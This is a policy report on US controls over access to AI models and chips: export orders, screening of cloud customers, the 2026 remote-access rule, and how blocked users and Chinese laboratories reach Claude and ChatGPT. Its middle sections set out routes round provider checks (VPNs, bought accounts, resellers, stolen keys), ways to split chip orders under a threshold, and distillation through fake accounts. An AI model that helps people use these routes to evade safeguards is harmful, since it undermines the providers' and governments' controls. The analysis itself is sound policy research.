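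Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for dangerous models under 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List. Other developers would then know which models the government was worried about. But listing a model does not make its use an export, so the dispute over release would remain.

### Sanctions law as a substitute

Sanctions law covers services more easily. Its main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), allows the president to restrict many kinds of transaction with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, already uses it to ban the supply of some cloud-based services to Russia. BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that a cloud provider might need OFAC's permission to serve certain places even though the service was not subject to the EAR. For a country already under broad sanctions,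 such as Iran, the government can therefore restrict access without claiming that a prompt causes an export.

Using sanctions law against all foreigners would be harder. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Fable 5 and its outputs arguably qualify, according to Harvard Law Review, and a customer suing the government has made this argument. But OFAC's version of the exception protects only material that already exists, and Fable writes its answers on request. The weights do exist beforehand, but Anthropic was not offering them to customers.

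The existing emergency orders are also a poor fit. Executive Order 13873, which declares an emergency over foreign threats to US information technology, mainly targets imports and leaves agencies to decide which countries or persons are adversaries. An order that barred Canadians as well as Russians would be hard to defend on that basis. OFAC has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, and Commerce can't simply adopt Treasury's broader view of services, because its powers come from a different statute.

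### Congress and the courts

The four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and requested answers by 26 June. They asked for the technical evidence, every legal authority behind the order, and the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk. They also wanted to know whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, who would decide to lift the order and by what criteria, and whether Commerce planned similar letters to other developers.

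Lutnick's 26 June letter on Mythos 5, quoted by Axios, referred to "diversion risks" and listed deemed exports among the transfers that no longer needed a licence. Fox Business quotes him using the same terms four days later, when he withdrew the remaining controls. Commerce therefore ended the licence requirement without giving up its claim that using a model can be an export.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. It also disputed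 that cloud access is a release.

Export orders are harder to challenge than most government decisions. ECRA exempts the actions Commerce takes under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot when they have nothing left to stop, although Legion could point out that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the requirement. No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December 2026.

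A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department the power it appears to have assumed in June. The department could regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the person and the item are in different places. The Commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

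Under this bill, the argument about release would no longer matter. A Chinese student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia would be accessing it remotely. The permanent resident in Texas and an American in Shanghai would not be affected. Commerce would still have to establish that the model was an item under ECRA.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see its passage as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since otherwise the House would have had little reason to pass it. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber does not change the meaning of a 2018 statute. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still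 lists it there.

BIS avoided this problem for advanced chips in November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS's rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies to transfers of the chips themselves, and shipping a chip abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. The same rule formally deleted the unused control on model weights. It gave Commerce no new authority over people who send prompts to Claude, so another letter like the one of June 2026 would face the same objections.

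## Screening the customers of cloud computing

A company that OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse to serve can still rent chips to run an open-weight model, or rent many more to train its own.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how many more chips it takes to train a large model than to run one. Its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it comfortably. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A cloud provider would notice an order for 2,000 chips, but an order for 16 looks like thousands of others. Screening by order size can therefore catch some customers who train large models, but it will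 miss most who only run one.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The first US plan for screening cloud customers was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", the industry's term for rented servers, storage and networks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added AI to the plan. It directed Commerce to require reports when a foreign person rented computing to train a model that could help with cyberattacks, and to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

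Commerce put both parts into a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required every US provider to have a written programme for identifying customers. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and the IP addresses used to access the account. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, the people who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25% of it. Americans would have been exempt from the full check, but providers would still have had to ask every customer for some information to determine who was exempt.

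Foreign resellers would have had to run the same kind of programme. The American provider would have had to make sure that they did, and to drop any reseller that failed to fix its problems. This matters because a customer in Jakarta may deal only with a local reseller, in which case the company that owns the servers sees only the reseller's account.

The report on a training run would have named the customer and given the expected number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the weights. As a provisional test of which models counted, the 2023 order used 10²⁶ operations on a large, tightly connected cluster. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it achieved 40% of that speed for 90 days, reaching 10²⁶ would take about 32,500 chips:

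10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,500

Few customers were renting on that scale in 2024. The identity checks, by contrast, had no minimum rental size and would have covered a foreign student renting one small server.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that criminals would pass the checks with stolen identities, while honest foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. They also complained about the cost and about having to collect personal data that foreign privacy laws protect. The training reports were also a problem because providers often promise not to look at what customers run. A provider can see that someone has rented 30,000 chips for three months, but it may have to ask the customer what they are for.

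After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order before Commerce had adopted the rule. That removed the instruction to require training reports. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirement, but it appears not to have done so.

### Egan and Heim's alternative

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a narrower scheme in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would apply only to customers above a threshold of computing power, so most cloud customers would not be affected. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Providers would verify the customers above the threshold, keep records and report any high-risk customers.

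Egan and Heim's main argument for regulating rented chips is that a provider can withdraw them. A government has little control over a chip once it has been sold and shipped, whereas a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They concluded that governments could allow customers ordinary amounts of computing and still stop a large training run, which is hard to do with a ban on selling chips.

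The two plans suit different aims. A hacker needs only a few servers, so a threshold high enough to spare most customers would also spare nearly all hackers. A laboratory training a frontier model needs a huge cluster, so to find one, the 2024 proposal would have collected millions of records about people who could not be training such a model. Egan and Heim's threshold would have to fall over time to keep covering models with the same abilities, because training methods have become more efficient, and each reduction would bring in more ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim also acknowledged that other countries would need to join the scheme, since customers could otherwise switch to foreign providers.

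### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control access to computing by country. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. The most favoured were 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, whose companies could obtain advanced chips with few limits. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS offered the middle group access to the best models and large clusters in return for safety and security measures. The least favoured group, made up of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained under the existing strict controls.

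Most countries, including India, Poland, Brazil and Singapore, were in the middle group. The rule gave each a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Trusted operators could build beyond that under separate authorisations, but an American or allied cloud company with the broadest authorisation could put no more than 7% of its advanced computing in any one middle-group country.

Small orders did not count against the allowance. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit for these orders as 26,900,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, spread over any number of shipments. Because BIS counted chips by buyer, someone who controlled five apparently separate companies could have tried to order five times as many.

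The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, under the classification 4E091. It covered closed-weight models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS exempted open-weight models, and closed ones less capable than the best open model, because anyone could already download a model at least as capable. A developer would have needed a licence or an exception to run its newest model on servers in India, but the control did not affect users in India who sent prompts to the same model in Virginia.

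Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing confusion about which parts still applied, because some of them restated older BIS guidance. BIS deleted most of the rule, including 4E091, in November 2026, but kept a few pieces, such as the worldwide reach of its control on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

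In the meantime BIS had made customer checks compulsory for one small group of data centres. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for certain chips going to China, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The buyer must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment before it leaves the United States. A data centre in Shanghai could therefore face stricter American rules about its remote customers than one in Kuala Lumpur.

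### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, became the best-known example of a gap in these rules. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier and had since bought close to $2 billion of Nvidia technology. US officials were investigating whether it was helping Chinese customers get round export controls. Nvidia said its own inquiry had given it no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips.

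The sums in later reports are much larger. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* ties her to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. He was back in charge by early December.

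These reports combine accusations of smuggling chips into China, which was already illegal, with accusations of renting them to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia, which was generally legal. BIS had advised since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not an export. In May 2025 it warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial customers.

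The existing headquarters test might have blocked Megaspeed's purchases anyway if its ultimate parent was in China. Press accounts disagree about the company's nationality, with Stan calling it a Singapore company and Johnson a Chinese one. An exporter with only a Singapore registration certificate would have had to trace the company's owners to find out where its ultimate parent was.

Smuggling may be the larger problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The estimate is hard to check because it comes from the authors' own data at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. If it is even roughly right, China already has a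 large supply of computing that no foreign cloud provider's customer checks cover.

### The new licence for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning that BIS put it into force before asking for comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule written by others.

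Its main provision is section 744.24 of the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, which is defined to include Hong Kong. The new test depends on where the customer is based, whereas Johnson's article describes a restriction on data centres *in* embargoed countries. The rule is aimed at cases such as a data centre in Japan with a large Chinese customer.

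The licence covers access that is "direct or indirect" and computing supplied "to or for" a covered company. This wording would apply to a Chinese company that rents through a reseller, and probably to a Singapore firm that trains a model on a Chinese client's behalf. BIS will judge applications case by case, without presuming that it will refuse them.

The test ignores the nationality of the person using the chips. A Chinese engineer at a German company can use any number of chips in Japan, but a German engineer's use counts towards the limit if he works in the Berlin office of a Chinese company. A minority Chinese shareholder does not trigger the licence requirement. But BIS expects data centres to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed places, presumably because a minority stake can be a sign that the real parent is hidden further up the chain of ownership.

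An operator can serve "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos in an app, without a licence, because BIS considers them comparatively harmless. The exception is awkward for operators because customers can use the same chips to train a language model. An operator that relies on it would need a contract limiting the use and some way to notice a change, but many operators promise customers not to look at their work.

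### What a supplier has to know

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 1,000 H100s to an operator in Osaka, and the operator has already promised the capacity to a Chinese company. If the server maker knows this, it needs a licence before it ships. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and a company can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. The server maker would have an obvious reason to ask if the operator were new, had no customers of its own and had a loan from a Chinese technology firm.

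The server maker can ship if it made proper enquiries and learned of no such plan. But the operator needs a licence when it later signs up the Chinese company. Morrison Foerster explain that this holds even for someone who took no part in the original sale. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so it can regulate a rental without calling it an export.

The chips also remain subject to US export controls when they are built into foreign-made equipment. Normally the EAR do not apply to a foreign product if its American content is below a certain share of its value. Section 744.24 has no such minimum, so the Taiwanese company could not avoid it by building a few American chips into an expensive server.

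The rule makes suppliers liable and leaves them to find out what they need to know about their customers, whereas the 2024 proposal set a fixed list of details to collect from every foreign customer. Large cloud companies already have staff who do this work. A small operator may instead turn away anyone with a Chinese-sounding name, which would be cheaper than tracing a customer's owners but would exclude many people the rule does not cover.

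### The threshold in chips

The licence requirement begins above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication is there because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, and BIS wanted a score that would not depend on which speed the manufacturer chose to advertise. For an H100 at 16 bits:

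989 × 16 = 15,824

The aggregate is the sum of the scores of all the chips, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the licensing regulations. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The requirement applies once a customer uses 759 of these chips. Fewer are needed if the chips are newer. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

The new threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is far below what anyone uses to train a frontier model. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the 2023 order and the Diffusion Rule. But in about five months they could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. The 16 chips that can run V3 come to about 250,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold.

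TPP measures how fast a cluster is, not how much work it does. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed the limit while using only 7,000 chip-days, but one that rented 700 for a year would stay under it while using 255,500. A limit on total operations, as in the 2024 proposal, would be more sensible for these two customers. But a provider knows the capacity a customer is renting when the contract is signed, whereas it would have to keep count of operations and would learn that the customer had crossed the limit only after most of the work was done.

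### Splitting an order

The obvious way to avoid a threshold is to split chips among several sites, each below the limit. BIS anticipated the simplest version of this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator can't treat two connected buildings with 400 chips each as separate.

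The table applies this to H100s in Japan, where the separate country requirement described below does not apply.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| One site gives a Chinese company 700 chips | 11.1 million | No |
| One site gives it 800 chips | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Two linked sites give it 400 chips each | 12.7 million together | Yes |
| Five unconnected providers give it 700 chips each | 11.1 million each, 55.4 million in all | No |
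| One site gives ten unrelated Chinese companies 100 chips each | 15.8 million in all | Depends on how BIS adds up customers |
| One site gives 800 chips to a Singapore shell company with a Chinese parent | 12.7 million | Yes, if the supplier knows |

In the fourth row, the Chinese company has 3,500 chips, more than four times the limit, but no provider has done anything wrong, and none can see the other four contracts. Banks face the same problem when someone splits a large deposit into small ones, so they report suspicious patterns to a central office that can combine the reports. A register of large computing contracts would serve the same purpose for chips, but governments and cloud providers would have to agree to share their customers' details.

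Some kinds of work are harder to split than others. Chips that train one model normally have to exchange results constantly, and long-distance connections slow this down. Researchers have developed methods that let distant clusters run separately for long periods and combine their results only occasionally, but these still add delay and engineering work. If the Chinese company connected its five clusters for a single training run, they might count as linked data centres, but each provider could be expected to apply for a licence only if it knew about the other clusters.

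The threshold is a bigger obstacle to training a new model than to using a finished one, because separate clusters can each hold a copy of a finished model and answer their own users without communicating. Clusters can also work separately when a company uses an existing model to produce large amounts of training data, for example for distillation.

The fifth row shows an ambiguity about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster writes of access for "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which makes more sense if the limit is combined. Under a combined limit, an operator with 50 small Chinese customers may need a licence when it adds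 one more, although none of them could train anything significant. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be among the main subjects of public comments.

### The deadline for existing customers

Some data centre operators were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on BIS deciding in time.

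An operator that continues to operate without a licence will "face future export restrictions". The threat is strong even where the legal position is uncertain. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has kept the same customers since has not obviously exported or transferred anything. But it will want new chips within a few years, and US export controls cover nearly all of the best ones. Morrison Foerster add that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which gives operators another reason to worry about a dispute.

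The deadline also affects customers. A Chinese company that has trained a model in Osaka may have to move its data and weights at short notice, most likely to a provider in China. If Chinese providers are short of advanced chips, that move would achieve the rule's purpose. Otherwise, the main effect would be that the Japanese operator loses a customer.

### Five countries with a risk of diversion

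The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce secretary can add others. All five were in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule. The new approach spares most of the other countries in that group but restores older licence requirements for some places, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

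For a company like Megaspeed, the country requirement could matter more than the customer test. Section 744.24 depends on officials establishing who is using the chips, but the country requirement makes a Singapore company get permission before the chips arrive, and BIS can refuse if it isn't satisfied with the company's answers. The requirement also burdens every other buyer. A Brazilian university that wants a few advanced chips for medical research now needs a licence because of what some companies in other countries may have done.

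Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. Amazon could therefore expand a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor would need one. The exemption is reasonable if American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but it also gives them a commercial advantage in five growing markets. The exemption does not apply to section 744.24, so Amazon would still need a licence to supply the same site if it knew that a Chinese customer there would exceed the threshold.

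BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. It has reason to want foreign governments' help, because American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without the Malaysian government's consent.

### What the rule leaves alone

The rule concerns chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Virginia does not appear to trigger it, because nobody exports anything. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it. The Remote Access Security Act, which is pending in the Senate, could close the gap for chips rented inside the United States. For now, the strictest new controls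 on renting American chips apply only abroad, although the government could enforce them most easily at home.

The rule also does not cover smaller customers. Someone who wants to run an open-weight model to write malicious code can rent 16 chips in any country, and section 744.24 gives the provider no reason to ask for a passport. The 2024 proposal would have covered this customer only if they were foreign and used an American provider.

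The rule also does not restrict ordinary use of a US model through an API, though this is less certain for a very large customer. If a Chinese company bought so much API use that an overseas data centre had to set aside 800 H100s to serve it, BIS could argue that the company had "indirect access" to the chips, even though it never chose what they ran.

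## How blocked users get access and how providers detect it

Someone in Shanghai can use Claude or ChatGPT without renting chips. They can make their connection look foreign, use an account that belongs to somebody in a permitted country, or pay a reseller to pass on their requests. Each account may look legitimate by itself, so providers often find these users by looking for links between accounts.

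### The main routes

A VPN gets around only the network-address check. The user may still need a foreign phone number and a foreign payment card, and may have to pass an ID check. Many people use VPNs for ordinary reasons, such as connecting to their company's network, so a provider that blocked all VPN traffic would lose legitimate customers.

A Chinese company's Singapore office does not have to disguise anything, because it has a real address, a local bank card and staff with valid documents. Colleagues in Shanghai may be able to use its account through the company's own network. Only an ownership check addresses this route. The Financial Times reported that Ant Group and ByteDance had gained access to Claude. According to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), the newspaper's sources said that Ant had used Claude Code, Anthropic's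 programming tool, "through workarounds". Free Press Journal also mentions VPNs and account workarounds.

A bought or borrowed account gets past phone, payment and identity checks because a real person in a permitted country has already passed them. The provider's best chance is to notice a change after the handover, such as a new device or different working hours.

A reseller serves many customers through its own accounts. The provider's checks on location, citizenship, ownership and identity then apply to the reseller, and the provider may never learn that the customers exist.

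Criminals can also steal an API key, which works for anyone who holds it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thieves who took AI keys from a company they had hacked and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

| Route | Whom the provider sees | Checks it defeats | What may still reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | A user at a foreign address | Network location | Phone number, payment card or ID |
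| Foreign subsidiary | A genuine local company | Location, payment and identity | Tracing the company's owners |
| Bought or borrowed account | The person who opened it | Phone, payment and identity | A sudden change of device or habits |
| Reseller | The reseller | All checks on the customer's status | Links between accounts and unusual traffic |
| Stolen API key | The key's owner | All checks on the user's status | An unexpected bill or unfamiliar activity |

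### ChatGPT in scientific papers

People who break a provider's rules have good reason not to admit it in a survey. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) instead looked for traces of ChatGPT in the wording of scientific preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate".

Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They applied the classifier to about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine and 106,000 in other fields, mainly physics, mathematics and computing. They counted a preprint as coming from a country without access only if none of its authors had legal access to ChatGPT.

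By August 2023, an estimated 22.3% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11.1% from countries where it was available. Adjusted for field and month, use over the whole period after ChatGPT's release was 7.9 percentage points higher in blocked countries in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in other fields. China's government also restricted ChatGPT, so many of the scientists there were probably getting around both its restrictions and OpenAI's.

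Chinese scientists may have used ChatGPT more because they often write papers in a second language and so had more to gain from it. Without the block, they might have used it even more. To account for language, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but China and South Korea differ in many other ways. More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the study mostly compares China with the rest of the world.

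Another weakness is that Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between blocked and permitted countries in the first ten weeks or so after ChatGPT's release. It was the only major public chatbot then, so traces of chatbot use from those weeks almost certainly came from it. However, scientists had barely begun to use ChatGPT. The study's baseline for biology and medicine was 2.6% of abstracts, close to the 2% or so that the classifier had wrongly flagged before ChatGPT existed. The large gap between countries comes from later months, when some scientists may have been using other models. Those models were much less popular, though, and the main Western ones had similar country restrictions. China's first major chatbot did not open to the general public until the end of August 2023.

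The study also counts papers rather than requests. A scientist who once borrowed a colleague's account to polish an abstract counts the same as one who used ChatGPT every day, so the block could have reduced heavy use without changing these figures much. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists may be better than other people at finding workarounds. The results are strong evidence that the block failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. The data end in March 2024, before OpenAI tightened its restrictions that July.

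In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 whose code used a language model through an API. In 21 of these (23%), the code sent requests to an unofficial reseller. By searching public code for the same resellers' addresses, the team eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Most of the authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. The true share could be higher, because researchers who knew they were breaking a provider's terms may have removed the address before publishing their code.

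### What resellers' customers get

Some resellers in China operate openly from offices. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that the market has grown rapidly. Neither observation shows how large the market is, and resellers have little reason to publish their sales.

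Zhang and colleagues bought access from three of the 17 services between September and December 2025 to find out whether customers got the model they had paid for. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service. They mainly did this by sending each model a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. This method was right 96% of the time on services the team had set up itself.

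In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers were unusually far from it. "GPT-5" from two resellers resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a seller would have little reason to supply secretly. These could be labelling mistakes or fingerprinting errors rather than deception. The 46% figure also covers only three popular services at one time.

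Resellers can deliver worse answers even when they supply the right model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in every case. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for another Gemini model. The team found no relationship between price and accuracy, but 24 combinations are too few to rule one out.

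Using resellers can make published research unreliable. In one jailbreak test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness when accessed through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

Customers also have little protection for their data. The reseller can read every prompt, and individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. They did not examine what resellers did with the prompts, but ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later allegation that laboratories bought users' transcripts from resellers. A programmer who pastes an employer's code into a resold version of Claude may be supplying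 training data to a competitor.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could shrink the reseller market by offering academic discounts and sponsored access. They also propose research partnerships in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries. Discounts would help scientists who use resellers because of the price, but a scientist in China would still need a legal way to use the official service.

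### The distillation campaigns

Resellers also supply the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation. The table gives the company's account of the three campaigns it reported in February 2026.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers and replies that avoid politically sensitive topics | Details attached to requests, which led to specific researchers |
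| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, data analysis and computer vision | Request details that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request details, the servers involved and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

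Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't easily check it. Distillation can also be hard to tell from ordinary work. Engineers at a Chinese laboratory might use Claude to write their own code, as Ant's staff reportedly did, and they too would switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic says that the volume and structure of the prompts differed from normal use. Its evidence about the prompts is strongest for DeepSeek, whose accounts sent prompts asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. These explanations are useful as training data, but few ordinary customers would want them in bulk.

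OpenAI has made similar accusations. Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' answers and got around the company's restrictions by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusations. In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called similar claims by the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". These denials do not address the accounts or researchers that Anthropic says it identified. Another objection is that AI companies have themselves trained on other people's work without permission. Lichtenberg (2026) treats the accusations as part of a long debate over what separates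 fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's position on fairness but does not show whether the laboratories used fake accounts.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, according to CyberScoop. ClawBeat gives a new figure for Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, which may cover a longer period of the same campaign.

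Some of the September allegations involve people who did not know they were using Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that the two laboratories sent their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The prompts included sensitive military and government data, which would have gone to an American company if the claim is true.

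The US government has supported the companies' account. In an April White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports. A State Department cable then asked American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu), according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

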